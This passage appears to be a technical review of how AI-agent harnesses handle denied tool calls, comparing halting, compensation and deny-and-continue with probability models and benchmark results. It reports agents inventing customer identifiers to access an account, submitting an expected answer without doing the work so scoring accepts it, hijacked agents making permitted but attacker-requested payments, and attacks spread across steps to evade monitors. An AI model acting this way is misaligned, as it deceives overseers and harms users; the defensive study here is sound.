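Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a looser arrangement, the saga, for work that takes too long to fit in one transaction. A saga consists of several smaller transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect immediately. Each one that the system might have to undo has a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will happen:

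- T1, T2, ..., Tn
- T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1, for some j smaller than n

Either the whole task succeeds, or the system undoes the completed steps in reverse order.

Undoing a step in this sense doesn't restore the earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, the system cancels a seat by subtracting one from the number of reservations. It can't write back the old number, because other passengers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) states more generally that compensation guarantees a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed if the transaction had never run.

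Garcia-Molina and Salem call this backward recovery. They also describe forward recovery, in which the system returns to a save-point, a stored state of the program between two transactions, and completes the missing steps. In the refund run, backward recovery would charge the customer 450 dollars to cancel the refund, which suits a run that a forged ticket had steered. Forward recovery suits a false halt, because the system would wait until somebody granted the missing permission and then continue with the ledger entry.

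Compensation can fail too, for example when the customer has cancelled the card and the new charge doesn't go through. arc42 recommends retrying a failed compensation and alerting an operator if it keeps failing. It also warns that a step which timed out may succeed late, after its compensation has already run. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that many developers can write and test a saga, but few handle server crashes correctly. They recommend durable execution, in which the system tracks its progress so that the compensations run even after a failure.

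In a fail-closed harness, the gate may deny a compensating action, because that action is itself a tool call. For example, an agent with permission to issue refunds may not have permission to reverse one by charging the customer. If the harness blocks all calls after the first denial, it needs an exception for compensating actions. The harness should probably carry these out itself, since it may have halted the run because the agent's behavior looked suspicious.

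*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Systems that support rollback do so in different ways. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM generates compensating actions when it constructs the workflow, while STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for an "undo agent" to reverse. *POLAR* objects that in both systems people can audit the rollback only after it has happened.

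The treatment of actions with no known compensation is a more serious weakness. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a manager that logs the agent's actions separately from the model's reasoning and compensates for them after a failure. If the manager finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This fails open, because a missing compensation may equally mean that the effect is permanent. The paper defends this choice on practical grounds. Printing, for example, cannot be undone, and raising an error whenever an agent tried to print would disrupt ordinary work.

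*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes a stricter approach. The operator's policy classifies each action in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and non-compensable actions need explicit authorization. The refund agent would then need authorization before emailing the customer. This seems the better default for payments and messages, although someone has to classify every tool correctly.

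### Resuming after a pause

A harness that pauses for approval has to save more than the data of the run. It also has to keep track of which approved actions are still outstanding and whether the approvals still apply. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether current models and frameworks do this. They define two obligations:

- **Refusal safety:** after a decision, no effect that it denies may occur, even if the agent later reverses the effect.
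- **Bounded authorization completeness:** every approved action must be complete within a set number of steps, as long as it is still authorized and feasible and its conditions still hold.

At any point, the outstanding work consists of the actions authorized by the latest decision minus the actions already completed.

A gate can enforce refusal safety by blocking calls, but it cannot enforce completeness that way, because completeness requires the agent and the harness to act. In the study, a baseline system that never acts prevents all 100 denied effects but completes none of the 100 approvals, while one that always acts completes every approval but also produces every denied effect.

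Deng and colleagues traced each failure by comparing the person's decision with the calls the model generated, the calls the harness executed and the resulting changes to the data. They attributed a failure to the model if it never generated an approved call, and to the harness if the model generated the call but the harness dropped it or executed it on an outdated approval.

In the test, three models each handled the same 100 retail customer-service cases twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection.

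| Model | Approved cases completed | Rejected cases with a denied effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The models left seven of 300 approvals unfinished and produced no denied effects in 300 rejections. With 100 rejections per model, each model's true rate of denied effects could still be as high as 3.7%. In a typical failure, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one order and then asked again about another cancellation that the user had already approved. Some of the seven are defensible. In one, the model noticed a price difference in an exchange and asked the user to confirm it.

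In a further 3,300 runs with approvals, the models left 68 unfinished, or about 2%. Deng and colleagues also gave the models a ledger of what the user had approved and what was already complete. With the ledger, all three models finished 150 of 150 runs on a subset of the tasks. The improvement was too small to rule out chance, but a ledger is easy to add and provides information a model needs to finish a run.

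### Approvals that the harness loses or applies too late

The harnesses failed more often than the models in these tests. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved effects after a pause. It recorded each approval, but if the run had paused at certain points where parallel branches meet or the path divides, it didn't reschedule the approved step. The business data was intact, and only the instruction to return to the unfinished branch was missing. All 672 rejections held. After Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling code, all 672 approvals went through.

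The study deliberately tested difficult transitions and repeated them on 42 source tasks, so the 50% is not a failure rate for CrewAI in general. The study does show that a harness can save all its data and still lose the record of what it was supposed to do next.

Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals in a different way. When a person approved two parallel cancellations in one combined reply, only one was carried out. This happened in all three tasks tested, with each of the three models, but no approvals were lost when the person sent them in separate replies.

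Agno, another framework, acted on approvals that no longer applied. In one banking test, the user approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but Agno still made the transfer in all four cases where the user approved it. In another test, the user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. In all four cases, Agno executed the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new instruction. Both faults appeared with all three models, so switching to a better model would not have fixed them.

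Agno's faults are worse for an operator than CrewAI's, because an omitted refund can go out later, once somebody notices, but a transfer that breaches the reserve has already happened. Zhu and Wang's system guards against outdated approvals by suspending the run whenever the policy or a relevant fact changes. The run can resume only after the remaining work is rechecked against current conditions. That check accounts for completed steps, so a new plan cannot regain resources that the run has already given up.

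A resumed run must also avoid repeating completed actions. *Always-On Agents* lists duplicated irreversible actions among the failures caused by replaying steps after a restart. If the refund run resumed at step 4 instead of step 5, the customer would be refunded twice and receive 900 dollars in total. Zhu and Wang give every request an identifier, so an exact repeat returns the stored receipt instead of executing again. The right place to resume is harder to determine if step 4 timed out and the harness has no record of whether the payment went through.

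### Workflows that ignore a rejection

A correct model and harness can't stop an action if the surrounding workflow ignores the decision. Deng and colleagues examined public workflows for n8n, a platform for connecting services into automated processes. Of the 59 workflows in which they could compare an approval with a rejection, 55 blocked the protected action after somebody chose Reject, and four carried it out.

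Three of the four workflows never checked the person's answer. One sent a response to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post, whichever option the person chose. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved". Changing the status to "Pending" fixed it. The people who designed the workflows made these mistakes.

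Four of the 59 workflows were faulty, or 6.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% to 16.2%. Deng and colleagues selected workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so the rate among all n8n workflows may differ. All four faulty workflows would have passed an inspection that only checked whether an approval step existed. To find the fault, a tester had to choose Reject and check whether the action still happened.

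## How often is a run stopped for nothing, and what does stopping early prevent?

When a run halts on the first failure, a gate that denies a harmless call causes a false halt. If the gate misses a dangerous call, the run continues and halting gives no protection. Let f be the share of harmless calls that the gate denies and m the share of dangerous calls that it misses. Anthropic's tests of auto mode found f = 0.4% and m = 17% for the full classifier, and f = 8.5% for its first stage alone. These rates are per call, so the rates for a run with many calls will differ.

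### False halts over a long run

Suppose every call in a run is harmless. The gate allows any one of them with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, it allows all n calls with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one false halt is:

P(false halt) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Checked calls in the run | f = 0.4% | f = 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4% | 41% |
| 20 | 7.7% | 83% |
| 100 | 33% | over 99.9% |
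| 500 | 87% | over 99.9% |

At auto mode's rate of 0.4% wrongful denials per call, a short run such as the six-step refund is fairly safe from a false halt, but the chance of one passes 50% by call 173. To lose no more than 5% of harmless 500-call runs, an operator needs a gate that wrongly denies about one call in 10,000, roughly a fortieth of auto mode's rate.

False denials cluster in certain runs, whereas the formula assumes they are independent. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks each call before execution, and 43.6% of its false positives were harmless uses of sensitive tools. A refund agent uses a sensitive tool in every run, while an agent that summarises documents may never use one. Since only the first denial in a run can halt it, fewer runs end in a false halt than the formula predicts. Whatever the correlation, the share of runs falsely halted lies between f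 and n × f, which for 100 calls at 0.4% means between 0.4% and 40%. Clustering also means that the same tasks are halted repeatedly, and restarting a run won't help if the gate misjudges a tool the task needs.

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) gives the same formula for a monitor that raises an alarm if any single step looks suspicious, and derives a limit on what such a monitor can detect. If an attacker spreads an attack over steps that each look ordinary, the monitor can catch more attacks only by raising more false alarms.

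The rate f also depends on the work the agent is doing. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* (besthub.dev) reports that auto mode blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions in the stress test where it missed 81% of dangerous ones. That rate, 19.8%, is about fifty times the one in Anthropic's sample, and it would end a run of ten calls in a false halt 89% of the time.

Changing the model can have a similar effect. *CURA* (2026) tests an alarm for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its false-alarm rate tripled when a stronger model planned the runs and the threshold stayed the same. If auto mode's 0.4% rate also tripled, the chance of a false halt within 100 calls would rise from 33% to 70%.

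### Repeated attempts at a dangerous action

Now suppose the agent is trying to do something dangerous, perhaps because planted text has hijacked it. Each attempt passes the gate with probability m. If the harness allows k attempts and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

P(breach) = 1 − (1 − m)^k

With m = 17%, the risk is 17% for one attempt, 43% for three and 98% for twenty. Three and twenty are auto mode's limits on denials. Halting on the first denial limits the agent to one attempt, which keeps the risk at 17% but cannot reduce it further.

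How much halting helps depends on the gate's miss rate. At the stress test's rate of 81%, the chance of a breach is 81% on the first attempt and 99% within three. Halting adds little then because the gate rarely denies anything. It also adds little to a nearly perfect gate, which would stop the later attempts anyway.

Evaluators who test a gate with one attempt per attack will underestimate the risk under deny-and-continue. The US standards agency NIST also advises them to measure hijacking attacks over multiple attempts.

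Most of the misses Anthropic examined happened because the classifier treated a vague remark as consent. That remark stays in the conversation, so a second attempt at the same action will probably get the same verdict as the first. If the classifier always repeated its verdict, the risk of a miss would stay at 17% however often the agent tried.

But an agent can learn from a denial and change its approach. If the miss rate rose from 17% on the first attempt to 30% on the second and 50% on the third, the chance of a breach within three attempts would be 71%. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide for an agent that varies its calls without learning from denials, but it overstates the risk from an agent that repeats itself and understates the risk from one that adapts.

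### How likely a denied call is to be dangerous

Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on how often denials are correct, and that depends on how rare dangerous calls are. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are dangerous and the gate denies 83 of them. It also denies 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless calls, which is about 400. Bayes' rule gives the share of denials that are correct:

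P(dangerous | denied) = 83 / (83 + 400) ≈ 17%

If about 1 call in 1,000 were dangerous, about five in six denials would block a harmless call, even though the gate correctly allows 99.6% of harmless calls. That share would fall to 32% if 1 call in 100 were dangerous and rise to 98% if only 1 in 10,000 were.

Less precise monitors raise far more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay in which general-purpose monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. If 1 run in 100 contained a successful attack, about 2% of the flagged runs would contain one.

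If a second denial were independent evidence about the same intention, it would raise the probability that the agent was attempting something dangerous from 17% to about 98%. This supports a low escalation limit rather than a halt at the first denial. The argument is weaker in practice, because a gate that wrongly denies a harmless call is likely to deny the retry too.

### Weighing further harm against lost work

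After a denial, the operator can compare the expected cost of continuing with the expected cost of halting. This takes six quantities:

- p: the probability that the denied call was dangerous
- q: the probability that a later attempt gets through if the run continues
- H: the harm it would do
- r: the probability that a harmless run still finishes after the denial
- V: the value of the finished work
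- C: the cost of clearing up what a halt leaves half done

Halting is better if:

p · q · H > (1 − p) · r · V + C

The rule assumes that the work of a run with a dangerous call is worth nothing, so halting such a run loses no value.

If p is 17%, as in the example above, and the agent has two more attempts, then q = 1 − 0.83² = 31%. If r is 90% and a halt leaves nothing to clear up, the operator should halt when the possible harm is more than about 14 times the value of the work. With nineteen more attempts instead of two, the threshold would drop to about 4.5 times, because a determined agent would almost certainly get through.

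An agent might edit product descriptions in a folder with version control, where a bad edit costs $5 to reverse and the finished job is worth $40. Continuing has an expected cost of under 30 cents, while halting costs about $30, so the run should continue.

Suppose the refund agent tries to pay 450 dollars to an account that doesn't belong to the customer. The shop can't get the money back, and an employee could handle the refund by hand for 10 dollars. The expected cost is about 24 dollars for continuing and about 7.50 for halting, so the harness should end the run. If halting also left bookkeeping errors that cost 20 dollars to fix, it would cost 27.50, and continuing would be slightly cheaper. Partial effects can reverse the decision when the other terms are close. In practice, p would probably be much higher here, since a payment to a stranger is more suspicious than the average denied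 call, so an operator should estimate p separately for each kind of action.

Asking a person may be better than either stopping or continuing. If a review cost $5 of the reviewer's time and the reviewer decided correctly, it would be the cheapest choice for the $450 payment. In *CURA*, stopping every flagged run cut the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, and handing those runs to a person instead avoided the loss.

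Continuing also uses computing power, which the rule leaves out. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without strict limits on network access, files and privileges. Under the limits, every agent solved fewer tasks at a higher average cost. Blocked runs tended to continue until they timed out or produced a wrong solution. Grok 4.5 had the largest cost increase, 167%, but its average rose only from about $0.52 to $1.39 per task. For most valuable work, the added cost hardly affects the decision whether to stop. It matters more when the task is impossible under the policy, as seven of the 89 were, because then r is zero and every further call is wasted.

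A gate that interrupts too often also leads people to switch it off, which removes its protection. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed.

### An aborting detector on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured an early version of halting on the first failure. The benchmark has 97 tasks in a simulated office, chat workspace, travel agency and bank, and an attacker plants instructions in the data that the agent reads. One defence it tested used a small classifier from the company ProtectAI to check every tool result. If the classifier flagged one, the harness aborted the run.

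With GPT-4o as the agent, the detector cut the attackers' success rate from 57.7% to 8.0%. But with no attacker present, the task completion rate fell from 69.0% to 41.5%, which Debenedetti and colleagues attribute to too many false positives. Under attack, the completion rate fell from 50% to 21%; stopping a hijacked run protects the user's money but leaves the task undone.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides a direct test of the false-halt formula. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for every task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, without any attacks, so every flag was a false alarm. A task counted as stopped if a detector flagged at least one of its tool results. The predictions below use the formula with the average number of tool results per task, which is about 3.5 for AgentDojo and about 2.3 for τ-bench.

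| Detector and benchmark | Harmless results flagged | Tasks stopped, predicted | Tasks stopped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 92% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard, τ-bench | 11.0% | 23% | 20.9% |

The formula overestimates the share of tasks stopped in all five cases, by 2 to 20 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because errors cluster and because the formula uses an average task length when some tasks are much shorter than others. Still, it correctly predicts that a detector that flags fewer than a third of harmless results can stop more than half of harmless tasks.

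Some of these false alarms are hard to anticipate. PIGuard gave its highest score to the message "Password updated." ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, so a test on ordinary text would have made it look safe for agents.

Newer detectors do far better. Horizon-Labs, from 2026, flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless results and caught 82% of the injected ones at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms. With such a detector, aborting on a flag would almost never stop a short, harmless task. The risk for long runs is less certain, because zero false alarms in 339 results is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. At that rate, a run with 100 harmless results would have a 59% chance of a false halt.

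### Longer tasks and helpful instructions

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks such as AgentDojo make defences look better than they are. Most AgentDojo tasks are short, and their data rarely contains instructions that the agent should follow. The 60 tasks in AgentDyn average 7.1 steps, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a shop's checkout may tell the agent to fetch a one-time password from the user's inbox. A detector that treats every instruction as an attack will block the task at that point.

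GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these tasks with no defence and no attack, 10% with PIGuard, and none with the ProtectAI detector. At the 30% false-alarm rate that Liu measured on AgentDojo, the formula predicts at least one false alarm in 92% of tasks of this length. The helpful instructions probably pushed the false-alarm rate higher.

The filters in this test discarded suspicious results and let the agent continue, but continuing did not ensure that the agent could finish its task. With Prompt Guard 2, the clearest example, GPT-4o completed 60% of tasks when there was no attack but only 20.8% under attack. With no defence, it completed 55.5% under attack. Prompt Guard 2 discarded the whole result whenever it detected an injection, including information the agent needed. It also missed some injections, so 27% of attacks still succeeded, down from 38%.

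Gates on tool calls also blocked useful work. GPT-4o completed 6.7% of the tasks with Progent, which updates its permissions as the run proceeds. Li and colleagues found that Progent's mistakes accumulated over long runs until it blocked nearly every useful tool.

The benefit of stopping early has also shrunk since GPT-4o. Without any defence, the standard attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in only 0.9% of cases, and an attack designed for the benchmark's scenarios succeeded in 3%. Yet PIGuard reduced the share of tasks that model completed from 71.7% to 13.3% when there was no attack. Li and colleagues caution that their attacks are weak against the latest models, so a skilled attacker might succeed more often.

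### Removing the flagged text and continuing

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues tested a more selective response in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). A second language model, the sanitizer, receives the user's task and each tool result, and removes any suspicious instructions from the result. The agent then continues with the cleaned version. The researchers compared the sanitizer with a detector on both benchmarks, again using GPT-4o.

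| Benchmark and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, none | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| AgentDojo, detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| AgentDojo, sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| τ-bench, none | 51.7% | 47.4% | 56.1% |
| τ-bench, detector | 6.9% | 5.7% | 0% |
| τ-bench, sanitizer | 59.1% | 63.9% | 0% |

(Their AgentDojo baseline of 83.0% is higher than the 69.0% in the original paper, so it is unclear whether the sanitizer costs some completed tasks or none.)

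The comparison favours removing planted text over aborting the run, but much of the difference comes from better detection. The sanitizer is a large model that is given the user's task, while the detector is a small classifier that isn't. With no attacker present, an equally accurate detector that aborted the run might lose no more tasks than the sanitizer. Under attack, however, even a perfect detector would lose the user's task every time it aborted, whereas removing the planted text can let the agent finish it.

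The 0% also depends on weak attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried progressively stronger attacks in AgentDojo's chat workspace, including some that a model refined over ten rounds with feedback from the defence, and 30% got past the sanitizer. An agent that continues after each cleaned result keeps reading whatever the attacker has planted next, so the attacker gets more of the attempts counted in the breach formula.

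A harness can also leave the tool result alone and block only the call that follows from it. In one AgentDyn case in *HARDE* (2026), a planted instruction led the agent to propose inviting a stranger to a code repository. The monitor blocked the invitation and pointed the agent back to its task, and the agent then uploaded the user's files as requested. Aborting the run would also have prevented the attack, but the files would not have been uploaded. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports more generally that guardrails that abort on detection improved safety but noticeably reduced the completion of harmless tasks, while giving the agent feedback and letting it continue improved both safety and task completion.

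On τ²-bench, the guardrail in *LEANGUARD* blocked 1,702 calls, and blocking single calls reduced task completion only slightly. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no guardrail, 70.9% when denials came with an explanation and 68.9% when they came without one. Only the 3.8-point drop between no guardrail and unexplained denials was statistically significant.

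## What do agents do when a call is denied and the run continues?

Under deny-and-continue, the agent decides what to do after a denial. In the 2026 studies, agents rarely gave up. Most tried something else, and some sent the same blocked request dozens of times. Whether they finished the task depended largely on whether the rules left another way to do it and whether the denial message specified what was missing.

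### Blocked actions and safe completions in *The Verifier Tax*

The most discouraging results come from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. Each model worked in three arrangements:

- **Tool-Calling:** the model proposes a call and the harness executes it immediately.
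- **Triad:** the same model acts as planner, actor and verifier in turn. The verifier checks each proposed action against general rules, such as confirming the customer's identity first.
- **Triad-Safety:** the verifier's instructions also contain the policy's own rules.

If the verifier rejects an action, the actor receives the criticism and revises its proposal. Three runs of every combination gave 2,970 episodes. An episode counts as a success if the final database is correct, and as a safe success if the agent also broke no rules.

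| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but safe success stayed under 5% in most settings. Sah and colleagues found that the recovery rate after a block was 21% in the airline tasks and near zero in retail. Setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

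Safe success was near zero without a verifier. Neither version of the verifier lowered it for either model in either domain, but neither fixed the problem. The word "tax" is therefore misleading, because it implies that the verifier reduced safe completions.

The interception rate can be 94% with almost no safe successes because the verifier wasn't checking for the most common violation. More than 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures in retail involved invented identifiers. In one case, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the model looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345 and gained access to an account. The verifier had instructions to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, so it would have allowed this call.

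The recovery rates should also be compared with the 21.3% success rate in episodes with neither a verifier rejection nor a tool error. Agents completed 18.7% of episodes with only a rejection, 13.1% of those with tool errors, and 7.7% of those with both. Harder tasks probably lead to more rejections and errors, so these gaps may overstate how much these problems reduce success. The near-zero recovery rate for retail is based on very little data, since GPT-OSS-20B had only three safety rejections there and no successes after them. In the airline tasks, the same model recovered from 32% of 25 such rejections.

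### Accepting the third rejected proposal

After three rejections in one turn, Sah and colleagues' harness executed the agent's last proposal anyway. They did this to prevent endless loops, but it made the gate fail open whenever the agent could not or would not comply. An operator who copied this design could not rely on the gate to stop an agent that kept proposing rejected calls.

The rule had little effect on the results because it applied in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier. In all 28, the verifier had given the same reason three times, so the agent was stuck and more attempts would hardly have helped. When Sah and colleagues went back through the logs and counted each of these episodes as a failure at the third rejection, only one success was lost. Ending the runs at that point would have kept at least 28 rejected actions from running, which is a good argument for a low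 escalation limit.

Over 95% of the 2,414 sequences of rejections ended after one rejection, because the verifier accepted the agent's next proposal. Many of those episodes still failed, but most episodes failed whether or not they included a rejection.

The weakness of the models limits the conclusion much more than the fail-open rule does. The agents completed only 5% to 29% of their tasks when nothing blocked them, so they are poor evidence of how a competent agent recovers. The same small model also served as the verifier. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased success only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 added nothing.

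Denials also explain few of the extra model calls. The planner and verifier run at every step, whether or not the verifier objects. An average episode with a verifier had between 11 and 14 extra calls but only about 1.2 sequences of rejections, each of which usually adds one revision and one new check. Most of the "tax" therefore comes from running the planner and verifier at every step, and a gate that needs less computation would avoid it.

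### Do agents look for another unsafe route?

Dantas and colleagues' review draws a stronger conclusion from the same study. They argue that an agent whose unsafe plan is blocked will search for another way to reach the same goal that gets around the check. They say this refutes the assumption that blocking unsafe actions is enough to make tasks end safely.

They also propose a mechanism, which they label their own hypothesis. Denials may be rare in training data, so a denial puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more mistakes, and each mistake leads to another unfamiliar situation. If the agent errs at a rate ε per step over T steps, its expected number of mistakes could grow like T²ε instead of Tε. None of the 38 studies in the review tests this.

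*The Verifier Tax* gives this reading little support. The "John Doe" lookup happened in the setup without a verifier, so no denial provoked it. Both models also broke rules in nearly all their successful airline episodes without a verifier. Dantas and colleagues themselves give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study in a narrow domain.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report a result in *NOMOS* that is closer to the behaviour the review describes. They tested a gate against planted instructions in AgentDojo's banking tasks. The gate refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made a payment that the planted text had asked for. Each of these payments went to someone already in the account's payment history, which the policy permits. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totalled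 $41,250.

It is unclear whether a denial caused these detours, because the agent may have misread the planted request from the start. They show that a hijacked agent can still do harm through permitted actions after the gate blocks the action the attacker preferred, although such cases were uncommon here.

### Twelve coding agents under stricter system limits

*The Verifier Tax* used small models, but Davidovich and colleagues tested coding agents that included some of the strongest available in mid-2026. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, pairs 12 models with harnesses and runs each pair on 89 tasks at three policy levels. The lowest level has no limits, the middle one removes administrator rights, and the strictest also makes most of the file system read-only and restricts the network to a fixed list of 205 domains.

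Nobody tells the agents about these limits. A blocked website returns the web's standard "forbidden" code, and a blocked write returns the operating system's usual error. The agents have to work out that a policy caused the error and what that policy still allows.

At the strictest level, success fell by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 (Claude Sonnet 5). Cost rose by between 16% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 167% (Grok 4.5), so the agent with the smallest drop in success had the largest percentage increase in cost. Small differences between agents are unreliable because each task had only three trials.

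Seven of the 89 tasks have no permitted solution at the strictest level. The following table covers the other 82.

| Outcome | No limits | No administrator rights | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Timed out | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for most of the drop in success. About 59% of the additional failures at the strictest level were time-outs and 37% were wrong solutions. Agents hardly ever stopped early, even though failing that way would have used the fewest resources.

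The agents spent the extra time mainly on workarounds. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks at the strictest level and read all 200 records. Almost all of the added cost came from the agent abandoning the blocked path and either building its tools from source code or finding substitute data. On one task, success stayed at 84% while the median cost rose 2.9-fold. On the other, success fell from 90% to 29% and the cost tripled. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

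Workarounds are legitimate in this benchmark because the policy permits whatever the system lets the agent do. They are less acceptable when a gate forbids one way of sending customer data and the agent looks for another. The agent cannot tell which situation it is in if all it receives is a system error.

### Repeated requests to a blocked address

Trials that ran into the network block had 10.5 denials on average, and one had 171. About 62% of the network denials were for an address that the system had already blocked in the same trial. The agents did not choose all of these attempts, since package installers often retry downloads automatically.

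Other denials produced far less repetition. Trials that lacked a privilege averaged 1.4 such denials, and trials that hit the read-only file system recorded exactly one. A likely explanation is that "read-only file system" sounds final, while a refused web request looks like a temporary fault that a retry or another mirror site might fix. If so, an operator could avoid many repeated calls by stating in the gate's denial message that the block is policy and will not change during the run.

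### What halting would have saved on seven impossible tasks

Six of the seven impossible tasks tell the agent to put files in a directory that the policy makes read-only. The seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, a model and dataset sharing site that isn't on the list of permitted domains. Agents received about ten denials per trial on these tasks and never genuinely solved one. In 13 trials of the seventh task, the agent submitted the expected number without obtaining the file, and the benchmark's scoring accepted it.

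Halting at the first denial would have lost nothing of value here and could have saved money. At the strictest level, the published cost of running all 12 agents once through all 89 tasks was about $1,325, of which about $200 went to the seven impossible tasks. Grok 4.5 spent $48 of its $123 on them. Without those tasks, its cost would have risen by 68% instead of 167%. The actual savings would be somewhat smaller, because an agent spends some of the money before its first denial.

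The same rule would have stopped many successful runs on the other tasks. Among the trials with complete logs at the strictest level, 675 included at least one denial. About 120 of these were attempts at impossible tasks, and the other 550 or so were attempts at solvable ones. Agents succeeded in about half of the attempts at solvable tasks, so halting at the first denial would have prevented about 280 successes, more than a fifth of the total.

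It is better to find hopeless tasks before the run starts. Davidovich and colleagues replayed each task's known solution under the strictest policy, and 50 of the solutions still worked. On those tasks, the agents' success rate fell by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and costs rose about 2.6-fold. An operator whose agent handles recurring tasks can run the same test by replaying a known working sequence of calls through the gate.

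On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, failed trials averaged 5.9 denials and successful ones 2.2, so the number of denials is a rough guide to whether a trial will fail on such tasks. This favours escalating after several denials rather than halting at the first, although a package installer's automatic retries could reach that limit within seconds.

### Gates that raised task success

Denials can also help an agent finish its task. Reddy and colleagues placed four fixed-rule gates in front of the airline tools of τ²-bench, which otherwise execute calls that the policy forbids. The gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a larger set of runs with new random seeds showed the same gain. The share of tasks it would solve in all five of five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. The success rate of the stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody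 has repeated that test.

Blocking helps here because a forbidden change leaves the database in the wrong state, which the benchmark counts as a failure. In one task, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents solved it in 16 of 16 runs with the gate and at most 1 of 16 without it, because the gate checks the booking record rather than the customer's story.

The gains came mostly from tasks where a gate denied a call. On those tasks, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on other tasks could have been due to chance. Gates brought no improvement on the retail tasks, whose tools already reject many forbidden calls.

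The four gates varied greatly in how accurate their denials were. A later audit found that all 161 denials by the cancellation gate were correct, but only 2 of 42 by the baggage gate were. Agents also did not always recover after a denial. On one task, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly made calls that the gate denied, and it failed all five attempts.

Yu and colleagues automated the writing of such gates. Their compiler, NOMOS, uses a language model to extract rules from a written policy, removes defective rules with fixed checks, and produces a gate that runs without a model. When the gate blocks a call, the agent receives the name of the rule and the policy sentence it came from.

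When the agent was an open model with 26 billion parameters, the gate raised success on the airline tasks from 39.2% to 47.6%. That difference could be due to chance, but the rise in safe success, from 32.4% to 47.6%, is statistically significant. On the retail tasks, success was roughly flat, at 52.4% without the gate and 50.2% with it. Safe success rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, but almost all of this gain disappears if one customer confirmation is allowed to cover several announced changes.

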